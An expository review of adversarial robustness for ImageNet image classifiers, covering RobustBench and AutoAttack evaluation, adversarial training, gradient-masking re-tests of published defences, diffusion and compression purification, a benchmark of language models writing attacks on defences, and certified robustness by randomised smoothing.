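AutoAttack is too slow to run on all 50,000 validation photographs, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and published the list, which everyone now uses. The perturbation budget is 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The leaderboard's organisers run the test themselves rather than rely on developers' own results. If another attack reduces a classifier's accuracy more than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also lists that lower accuracy in a separate column.

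Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, were surprised to find that classifiers were harder to attack when tested on larger pictures, with the budget per colour value kept at 4/255. Robust accuracy for their largest classifier rose from 57.7% on pictures 224 pixels wide to 59.4% on pictures 320 pixels wide, according to figures that Wang and colleagues collected. By the weighted-sum argument, the larger pictures should be easier to attack, because they have about twice as many values. That argument explains why small changes can add up, but it does not predict how robust a real network will be.

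RobustBench excludes some defences because AutoAttack cannot test them reliably:

- *Zero gradients.* Some defences round the colour values to a few levels. Tiny changes then usually have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero even though slightly larger changes may still cause an error.
- *Randomness.* If the classifier adds random noise, its gradients differ from run to run, and so may its answer to the same photograph. Even the definition of robust accuracy then needs revising.
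- *Optimisation before answering.* Some classifiers solve a small optimisation problem for each picture. Computing a gradient through that process is very expensive or impractical.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences, unless they come with a mathematical proof, often obstruct the attack without making the classifier much more robust. They concede that the rules could discourage research on these defences, and promise to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test. For now, the leaderboard ranks a classifier only against others that AutoAttack can test reliably.

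### What a measured robust accuracy means

A successful attack proves that a photograph is not robust. A failed attack proves nothing, since a better one might have succeeded. If R is the true robust accuracy on a set of photographs, and R₁, R₂, … are the shares that survive different attacks, then

R ≤ min(R₁, R₂, …)

so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. Calculating R exactly is out of reach for large networks; the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no one knows a method that is fast in all cases. Mathematical proofs can supply a lower bound, though often a very low one.

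Rankings based on upper bounds are also less certain than they look. If one classifier scores 60% and another 58%, the second could still be more robust if the attacks worked better against it. The defence MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench now lists it at 73.10% because of an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence.

Testing only 5,000 photographs adds an error that can go either way. For a robust accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen photographs, the 95% margin of error is about

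1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.71 and n = 5,000, this comes to 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The margin is smaller for a difference between two classifiers, because both are tested on the same photographs and only those where their results differ affect the margin. If exactly one of the two withstands the attack on 500 of the 5,000 photographs, the margin for the difference is about 0.9 points. The randomness within AutoAttack hardly matters. When Croce and colleagues repeated the test of one ImageNet classifier with four random seeds, the standard deviation of the results was 0.01 points.

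The 1.3-point margin of error accounts only for sampling error. Attacks can also fail to find adversarial examples that exist, and a larger sample would not fix this.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training photographs. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each photograph that the budget allows:

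minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The maximum inside the sum is the attacker's problem from above, and the defender chooses the weights that minimise the sum. In practice, the training program runs a few steps of PGD on a batch of photographs against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. It attacks the next batch using the new weights, so the classifier cannot just memorise one set of altered pictures.

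Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, researchers save time by using very few steps. *Generalist++* (2025) used three instead of the ten common on smaller datasets. Three steps only roughly approximate the perturbation that most increases the loss, so the classifier is not guaranteed to withstand a longer attack. A good score under AutoAttack is therefore more informative, because AutoAttack is much stronger than the attacks used in training.

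Early robust accuracies on ImageNet were modest. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on four ResNets from 2019 and 2020, most of them ResNet-50s, and measured robust accuracies between 27.7% and 39.1%. They used 1,000 photographs, so each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Singh and colleagues showed how much the details of training affect robust accuracy by changing one thing at a time in a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The basic version, which included a redesigned input stage, had a robust accuracy of 37.6%. Starting from the weights of an ordinary ImageNet classifier instead of random ones raised this to 42.2%. Heavy augmentation (blending, erasing and distorting the training photographs) raised it to 47.5%, and training for 300 passes through the data instead of 50 raised it to 49.5%. Training with heavy augmentation failed when the team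 started from random weights, so the order of the changes mattered. Their best small classifier reached 50.2% and a larger one 56.3%, beating earlier work by 5.8 and 2.8 percentage points respectively.

ConvStem, the redesigned input stage, helped most against attacks that the classifiers had not been trained against. A standard ConvNeXt cuts the picture into separate patches, four pixels wide, whereas ConvStem passes overlapping filters over it. In the basic version, this raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy by only half a percentage point, but it raised robust accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% under ℓ2 attacks and from 8.8% to 18.6% under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the individual changes. Robust accuracy at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm is evidently a poor predictor of robust accuracy under another norm.

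As of July 2026, the top ImageNet entry on RobustBench was a Swin-L, a large transformer, with MeanSparse added. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists its robust accuracy as 62.12% and its clean accuracy as 78.80%. MeanSparse modifies a classifier after adversarial training by suppressing small variations of its internal features around their averages. These variations matter little for clean accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them. Given the drop on CIFAR-10, an adaptive attack might lower the robust accuracy on ImageNet too.

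Wang and colleagues had already reported a much higher result in 2024. Their method, AdvXL, reduces the compute needed for adversarial training enough to use a network with a billion weights and a dataset of over a billion pictures. The largest classifier first trained on 5.12 billion samples that were 84 pixels wide, with about a seventh of the usual pixel count, under a two-step attack. It then trained on 38.4 million full-size samples with a three-step attack, and finally on 6.4 million samples at 336 pixels. Most of the pictures came from the web with captions instead of ImageNet labels. A separate language network turned each caption into a list of numbers, and the classifier learned to produce a matching list from the attacked picture.

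AdvXL's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.0% on the 5,000 photographs that RobustBench uses, and its clean accuracy was 83.9%. Training it took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous best classifier. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have taken around 250 times as much without the less computationally intensive first stage. Nobody appears to have published a higher robust accuracy at this perturbation budget since.

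| Classifier | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2020 | 52.9% | 25.3% | Croce and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 2023 | 75.2% | 56.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Swin-L | 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |
| AdvXL (ViT-g/14) | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

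All five results come from AutoAttack at 4/255, but AdvXL's training pool had roughly a thousand times as many images as ImageNet-1k. AdvXL is also not among the models that Bunzel took from RobustBench, so its result comes from its developers' own test.

Wang and colleagues' smaller experiments suggest that the additional data was essential. They trained ViT-L and the larger ViT-H on ImageNet-1k and attacked both with 20 steps of PGD. ViT-H took over three times as much computation to train and scored only 0.2 points higher, at 54.9%. When they added 13 million labelled photographs from the full ImageNet database, ViT-H's advantage grew to 2.2 points. With web data, ViT-H reached 68.2%.

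### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training makes classifiers worse at recognising unaltered photographs. Papers on robust classifiers usually report accuracy on such photographs but seldom include an ordinary classifier's score for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison for the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench, using the published accuracy of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture or the nearest standard one. The robust models scored 8.52 percentage points lower on average. The largest drop was 20.51 points, and one model scored 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart.

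The accuracy gap depends on which ordinary classifier the robust models are compared with. The best one in Bunzel's list has an accuracy of 91.0%, and the robust models average 17.88 points lower. Much of that difference comes from better architectures and additional data, so the matched comparison is a fairer measure of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy.

Even the matched figure is approximate. Bunzel collected the ordinary accuracies from papers and software libraries instead of measuring them under one protocol. For some architectures, the reference classifier was trained with an older recipe although a better one exists, and a stronger reference would make the loss of accuracy look larger. RobustBench also measures clean accuracy on its 5,000 photographs, while developers of ordinary classifiers generally use all 50,000. If the smaller set is easier or harder than the full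 set, the results for all 30 models shift in the same direction.

Some theorists argue that a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the trade-off holds for a given network and dataset but shrinks with more data. Using three attack steps instead of one in the final stage of training raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%. Using larger networks and datasets raised both.

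Adversarial training also affects how reliable a classifier's probabilities are. Croce and colleagues found that most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities imply. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points, compared with 4 for an ordinary classifier, though simply rescaling the logits removed much of the gap.

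Ordinary classifiers fail almost completely under attack. One CIFAR-10 classifier in Croce and colleagues' comparison has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

### Finding the smallest change that succeeds

AutoAttack tests whether a classifier withstands changes up to one fixed budget. If 0.1/255 and 3.9/255 are both within that budget, a photograph misclassified after a change of 0.1/255 counts the same as one that needs a change of 3.9/255. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest change that causes any wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues also searched for the smallest change, but they required a specific wrong answer.

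Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of photographs with d(x) > ε, where d(x) is the size of the smallest change found that makes the classifier misclassify photograph x. Suppose the distances for five photographs are 0 (the classifier was wrong from the start), 2/255, 3/255, 5/255 and 9/255. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 2.5/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. One set of attacks therefore gives a robust accuracy for every budget. Each value is an upper bound, because the attack may have missed a smaller change.

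Which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues compared two ImageNet classifiers, one of which had the higher accuracy under attack at 4/255 (53.9% to 45.2%) but fell behind at larger budgets. When they ranked ten ImageNet classifiers with AutoAttack at a range of ℓ∞ budgets, each classifier's rank changed by at least two places. They found only one pair that switched order above 4/255, so most of the reordering presumably happens at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

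No single minimum-norm attack is best for every photograph, so Scionis and colleagues combined several and kept the smallest change that any of them found. They repeatedly gave more computing time to whichever attack produced the largest improvement per pass through the network. They chose the combination using 17 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested it on 13 others, with up to 12,000 passes per photograph.

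Over the whole ℓ∞ curve, the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 classifiers. This comparison somewhat favours the new method. AutoAttack does not produce a curve, so the team ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve flattens towards zero, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

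The new attacks made more difference under the ℓ2 norm. They matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers at the usual budget, and lowered one ImageNet classifier's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Researchers have worked hardest on ℓ∞ attacks, which may have left less room for improvement.

Scionis and colleagues also propose ranking classifiers by the area under the curve, to avoid choosing a budget. This still involves a choice, because the area gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where even the most robust classifier in the comparison has failed on every photograph. A single very robust photograph can set that limit, possibly far above 4/255, where the changes are no longer small and some may alter what the picture shows. The curve itself is more useful than the area because readers can look at the range of budgets that matters for their purpose.

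A short test is sometimes enough to reject a new defence. More computation can only lower a defence's curve, so if it is already below an established defence's measured curve after 4,000 passes per photograph, a longer test will not raise it above that curve. The established defence's curve is also an upper bound, though, and a better attack might lower it further. All the attacks in the combination follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could pass this test without being robust.

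## Re-tests of published defences

The designers of a new defence usually measure its robust accuracy themselves, and a weak attack will overstate it. In a re-test, other researchers take the published defence, often with its original code and weights, and look for adversarial examples within the designers' threat model. If they find many more than the designers did, the original claim was wrong. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 re-tests had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

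### Three causes of gradient masking

Many of these defences had masked their gradients, often without their designers noticing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes of this masking and a way around each.

*Non-differentiable steps.* If a defence g rounds the colour values before the classifier f sees a picture x, the gradient is zero. But g(x) still looks much like x, because a defence that changed pictures drastically would ruin clean accuracy. The attacker therefore runs the real defence to get the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if g had done nothing:

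∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If g changes the picture too much to ignore, the attacker can replace it in the gradient computation with a smooth function that approximates it.

*Randomness.* If the defence alters each picture at random, the attacker computes the gradient for k random draws t₁, …, tₖ and follows the average, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

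∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

*Vanishing gradients.* Some defences adjust the picture in a long loop before classifying it. The gradient through the loop is a product of many factors, so it can vanish (200 factors of 0.9 multiply to less than a billionth) or, if the factors are above one, explode. The attacker can get around this by searching only among pictures that the loop, g, leaves unchanged. If a function h produces such pictures from a list of numbers z, then g(h(z)) = h(z), and the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to z without going through the loop.

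### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven masked their gradients, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partly. Because the team included every paper that met their criteria, seven in nine is a fair estimate of how common gradient masking was among such defences at that conference. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their robustness claims held up in the tests.

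Only two of the nine defences claimed robustness on ImageNet. The team attacked these using 1,000 randomly selected photographs, trying to make the classifier assign each one a randomly chosen wrong category. This is harder than causing any error, but more meaningful on ImageNet, where confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman counts as a mistake.

Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed one of the two defences, which transforms images before classifying them. The transformations included JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and filling them in again, and rebuilding the picture from patches of unaltered photographs. In the original tests, the strongest versions kept more than 60% accuracy. BPDA and EOT together reduced this to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget used in those tests.

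The other ImageNet defence, from Xie and colleagues, resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Their best attack on it left an accuracy of 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging gradients over those choices, even though they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries. The perturbation budget was about 8/255, twice what is now usual on ImageNet.

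Two years later, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack by its own designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether these attacks were good enough. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and circumvented all of them. Because they chose the defences for variety, this result does not give a failure rate for the whole field. But they reported every defence they had selected, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

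Some of the original tests had failed for simple reasons. One defence, a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, had a published accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 at a small perturbation budget. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from three different starting points cut it to 7%, and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero. Other designers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had worked on an older one, but had not adapted it to their own.

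Tramèr and colleagues re-tested only one of the thirteen defences on ImageNet, a detector by Hu and colleagues. It rejects a picture if random noise changes the classifier's output too much, or if an attack would need too many steps to change the answer. Ordinary adversarial examples tend to fail one of these checks, because they are either barely misclassified or misclassified with unusual confidence. The detector's designers had tried to evade both checks with a four-term loss that is very hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confidently misclassified picture, blended it with the original, and searched for a mixture that passed both checks. Accuracy on ImageNet fell below 1%, and the detector caught none of the altered pictures.

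Several defences turned out to reduce robustness when added to adversarial training. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. Its adversarially trained version scored 50% on CIFAR-10 under the original attack but 32% under a better one, while the same network scores more than 40% with adversarial training alone. The defence probably also weakened the attacks used during training, so the classifier learned from adversarial examples that were too easy.

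### Cleaning the picture first

ME-Net and the ImageNet transformations are purification defences, which try to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. They are attractive because they don't require retraining the classifier or guessing which attack will be used.

After simple transformations failed, designers turned to generative models, which learn what natural pictures look like. PixelDefend, one of the 2018 defences, used such a model to make each picture more probable. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9%.

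DiffPure, from 2022, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures step by step. It adds random noise to the incoming picture, and the model then removes it. The noise must be strong enough to hide the attacker's changes but weak enough to leave the object recognisable. DiffPure is hard to attack because it is random and because computing a gradient through all the denoising steps takes more memory than a graphics card has. Its designers saved memory with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient with a numerical solver. They reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

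Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the adjoint method's gradients were misleading. They instead computed gradients directly through a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% with the adjoint gradients and 46.84% with theirs. With the same direct gradients, AutoAttack reduced accuracy only to 63.60%, which shows that the standard test is poorly suited to a randomised defence. Lee and Kim used 512 images, so the margin of error is about four points, far too small to explain the gap between the two PGD results.

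On ImageNet, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 had 38.71% accuracy under attacks of size 4/255, about the same as the 39.11% of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. An improved version of DiffPure from the same paper, which cleans each picture eight times and averages ten runs, scored 42.15%. These attacks ran for only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet figures are probably less reliable.

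BPDA had also made diffusion defences look too strong. When the attack computed gradients as if DiffPure left the image unchanged, measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.45%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation fails because diffusion models make larger, structured changes even to clean images, whereas JPEG and blurring filters stay close to the original.

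*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also casts doubt on whether purification removes the attacker's changes. It found that these defences had little ability to do so when the attacker knew their random choices. On this account, most of the protection comes from the attacker not knowing which noise the defence will add. A real attacker would not know it either, so the finding does not refute the measured accuracies, but it suggests that attacks that average over more noise samples could lower them. *ADBM* (2024) describes such an attack, which also obtains the full gradient by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. This takes a lot of computation, but the attacker no longer needs to use a shortened version of the purification process.

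A 2025 attack called DiffBreak makes smooth, large-scale changes that resemble natural variation, which a denoiser is unlikely to remove. It keeps them unobtrusive with a measure of perceptual similarity instead of the usual norms. In tests on CIFAR-10 in *TARO* (2026), the attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure and a simpler one-step defence to 0.0%. This undermines the broad idea that a diffusion model can restore any tampered picture, but it does not contradict a claim about ℓ∞ changes of a fixed size, because DiffBreak is not held to that limit. *TARO* also proposes a defence that withstood the attack much better, though that result comes from the defence's own designers.

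### Compression that invents detail

File compression takes less computation to clean a picture, and it works by discarding fine detail that an attack may depend on. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attacked several compression methods on ImageNet. With JPEG, accuracy on 5,000 photographs fell from 71.02% to 0.26% under 400 steps of PGD at 4/255.

Hyperprior, a neural compression method, seemed almost invulnerable in the same test, with 78.92% accuracy under attack and 79.20% without. Replacing its gradients with random numbers gave nearly the same result, so the real gradients were useless to the attacker. When the team trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients instead, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

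CRDR, another neural method, was more robust. It has an adjustable "realism" setting. At high realism, it fills in lost detail with plausible invented texture, such as a leaf-like pattern where the original leaves were.

| PGD steps at 4/255 | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
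| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

High realism does better partly because its clean accuracy is higher, but it also seems to make attacks harder. Of the photographs classified correctly with CRDR when there is no attack, 31% are still classified correctly after 400 attack steps at high realism, compared with 17% at low realism. Räber and colleagues argue that this effect is not gradient masking, because ten-step attacks worked better with CRDR's true gradients than with substitutes, the opposite of the result for Hyperprior. They acknowledge some masking at both settings, however. The 19% is also only about half of what adversarial training achieved with a ResNet-50 in 2020.

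The table also gives reason to doubt the diffusion results. High-realism CRDR lost almost half of its ten-step accuracy when the attack ran longer, and nobody has attacked Lee and Kim's defence on ImageNet for nearly as long. Räber and colleagues note that Lee and Kim's defence had been tested only against the attack that broke its predecessor. In their own small test at 8/255, the defence's accuracy dropped to about 20%. Larger tests are slow because the defence needs over an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR. Cleaning 5,000 images once would take over 50 hours, and an attack has to repeat some version of that hundreds of times.

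Purification also does not add to the protection from adversarial training. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion model in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, robust accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. Räber and colleagues tried CRDR with eleven robust classifiers from RobustBench, and accuracy fell for all of them.

### Errors at the top of the leaderboard

Some highly ranked RobustBench entries consist of an adversarially trained classifier with an extra component. For three of them on CIFAR-10, later attacks gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack had:

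| Added component | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Classifier without the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

Under AutoAttack, each component seemed to improve the classifier. Under the better attack, each combination scored below the classifier on its own.

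The attacks were simple. MeanSparse suppresses small feature variations, which also flattens the gradient. Once BPDA supplied a usable gradient, the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of both MeanSparse entries. Images made by attacking the original classifier were enough to fool the version with the neural ODE, a block meant to pull altered features back to stable values.

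On ImageNet, the Swin-L with MeanSparse is 2.5 points more accurate under AutoAttack than the same network without it. The tailored attacks on CIFAR-10 lowered the accuracy of the two MeanSparse entries by 2.2 and 3.1 points, and a similar drop on ImageNet would remove most or all of that gain.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons. Re-tests have since supplied examples of most of them:

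- *A single large step works better than many small ones.* The longer attack has more chances to succeed, so it has probably got stuck.
- *An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.* A CIFAR-10 defence that encoded colour values in discrete levels scored 80% under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on pictures made to fool a different network. A better white-box attack took it to 30%.
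- *An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures.* One defence that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested kept nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so the attack must have been at fault.
- *Random changes find errors that gradients miss.* Thousands of random attempts brought one MNIST defence below 50% after standard attacks had failed.
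- *A larger budget does not help.* Under attacks that used its own gradients, Hyperprior's accuracy was 79.06% at 2/255 and still 77.84% at 16/255.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, adds routine checks. Tramèr and colleagues draw on it to recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, which would make the last sign easy to see, and confirming that more steps and more random starting points make little difference. They also advise keeping the attack as simple as possible, because a simple attack's failures are easier to diagnose.

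Passing these checks does not rule out gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observe that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. Some defences that add random noise inside the network mask their gradients without showing all five signs.

### Re-tests by language models

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they re-tested, and on two of those it only partly succeeded where their own attacks succeeded completely. Unlike AutoAttack, a language model can read a defence's code and write a new attack, and Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well this works.

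AutoAdvExBench contains 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The published defences came from a search of about 612,000 papers, which found 211 distinct defences with public code. Most would not run after several hours of effort, usually because of outdated software. To break a defence, a language model had to alter 1,000 images so that the defence's accuracy fell below half of its original value.

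Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences, the most of any model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified ones. The program that guided the models split the work into four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the real defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack then worked on 13, and a full PGD attack on 11. When a defence masked its gradients, the model never found a way to fix them. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

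These results date from March 2025. Language models have become far better at programming since then, so the success rates are a poor guide to what current models could do. Attacks cost only about $0.50 to $4 per defence at the time. Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking an implementation in the benchmark does not refute the published defence, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings.

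### When a re-test fails

Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Surviving a list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness. When a re-test fails to break a defence, the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the attackers tried and whether they had run out of ways to improve their attack.

The team expected one of the thirteen defences, a set of adversarially trained detectors, to withstand their attack because its design looked sound. The attack lowered the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37%. They believe 37% is close to the true value because both the defence and the attack are simple, and because doubling the number of steps and starting from ten random points improved the attack by only one more percentage point. They acknowledge that this is an empirical judgement.

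A robustness claim is more credible when years of attacks have failed to refute it. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims that Madry and colleagues made for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and listed its accuracy under attack as 47%. Many people have attacked the classifier since then, and RobustBench now lists its accuracy as 44.04%, only about three points lower.

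Few defences receive that much attention. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers do not usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so re-tests tend to appear only when someone breaks many at once. The lack of a published successful attack on a defence therefore often means that nobody has seriously tried to break it.

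## Mathematical guarantees of robustness

A mathematical proof of robustness establishes a distance around a photograph, called the certified radius, within which no change can alter the classifier's answer. The proof does not depend on how thoroughly the classifier has been attacked. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test photographs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius.

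### Why exact verification has not reached ImageNet

Many image networks, including ResNets, consist largely of units called ReLUs, which leave a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If no unit's input could change sign within the perturbation budget, the network would behave as a weighted sum within that budget, and the worst change would be easy to find. Each unit whose input can have either sign splits the problem into two cases, so 100 such units can split it into as many as 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

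Exact verifiers use logic solvers or integer programming to rule out most cases without checking them one by one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and that those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn. By comparison, a ResNet-50 has about nine million ReLU activations per photograph.

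Conservative methods save computation by overestimating how much altering a picture can change the network's output. Some compute, for each layer, a range that is sure to contain every value an altered picture could produce. If one category scores highest throughout the final range, the classifier's answer is certified. If not, the result is inconclusive, and the classifier may still be robust. The overestimates tend to grow from layer to layer, and in 2019 none of these methods worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

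### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the category c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The noise is Gaussian and independent for each colour value, with standard deviation σ on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used this idea to certify an ImageNet classifier, but their proof gave smaller radii than necessary. Cohen and colleagues proved that if f gives the top answer with probability p > ½, then g's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

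R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

To see why, suppose 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph get the answer "goldfish". An attacker who changes the photograph by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so the share of goldfish answers can only fall gradually. It falls fastest if f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with every other answer on the side the cloud is moving towards. In this worst case, the share of goldfish answers after the shift is

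Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

A change of size 0.4 therefore leaves at least 68% of the copies labelled goldfish, and this guaranteed share falls to one half at 0.64. The proof assumes nothing else about f, so gradient masking cannot affect it. R is also the largest radius that can be proved from this information, because some f with a flat boundary has the same p and changes its majority answer just beyond R.

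The simple formula treats all the other categories as a single rival, so it certifies nothing when p is at most one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that a separate bound on the runner-up's probability can still give a positive radius. The full formula is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two answers. If these are 45% and 10%, with the rest of the answers spread over many other categories, σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.29.

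### From a sample to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that answer appears.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 99.9%.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the answer and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), with the bound in place of p. Otherwise, abstain.

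The second step needs new copies because an answer chosen for doing well in one sample tends to look better in that sample than it really is. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.897, which reduces the radius at σ = 0.5 from 0.64 to 0.63.

Abstaining means giving no answer, which counts as a failure in certified accuracy. The remaining 0.1% is the failure probability, the chance that the procedure returns a radius within which g's answer can change. This probability applies to each photograph separately, and the team tested 500 ImageNet photographs, so the expected number of wrong certificates is at most 0.5.

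The sample size also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the maximum is about 3.2σ. Certifying a large radius therefore requires strong noise, which hides detail that the classifier needs.

### Results on ImageNet

A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy photographs. With a noise level of σ = 0.25, it had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, their best certified accuracy was 12%, using σ = 1.0, and clean accuracy fell to 44%. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 to 56% by adding adversarial training.

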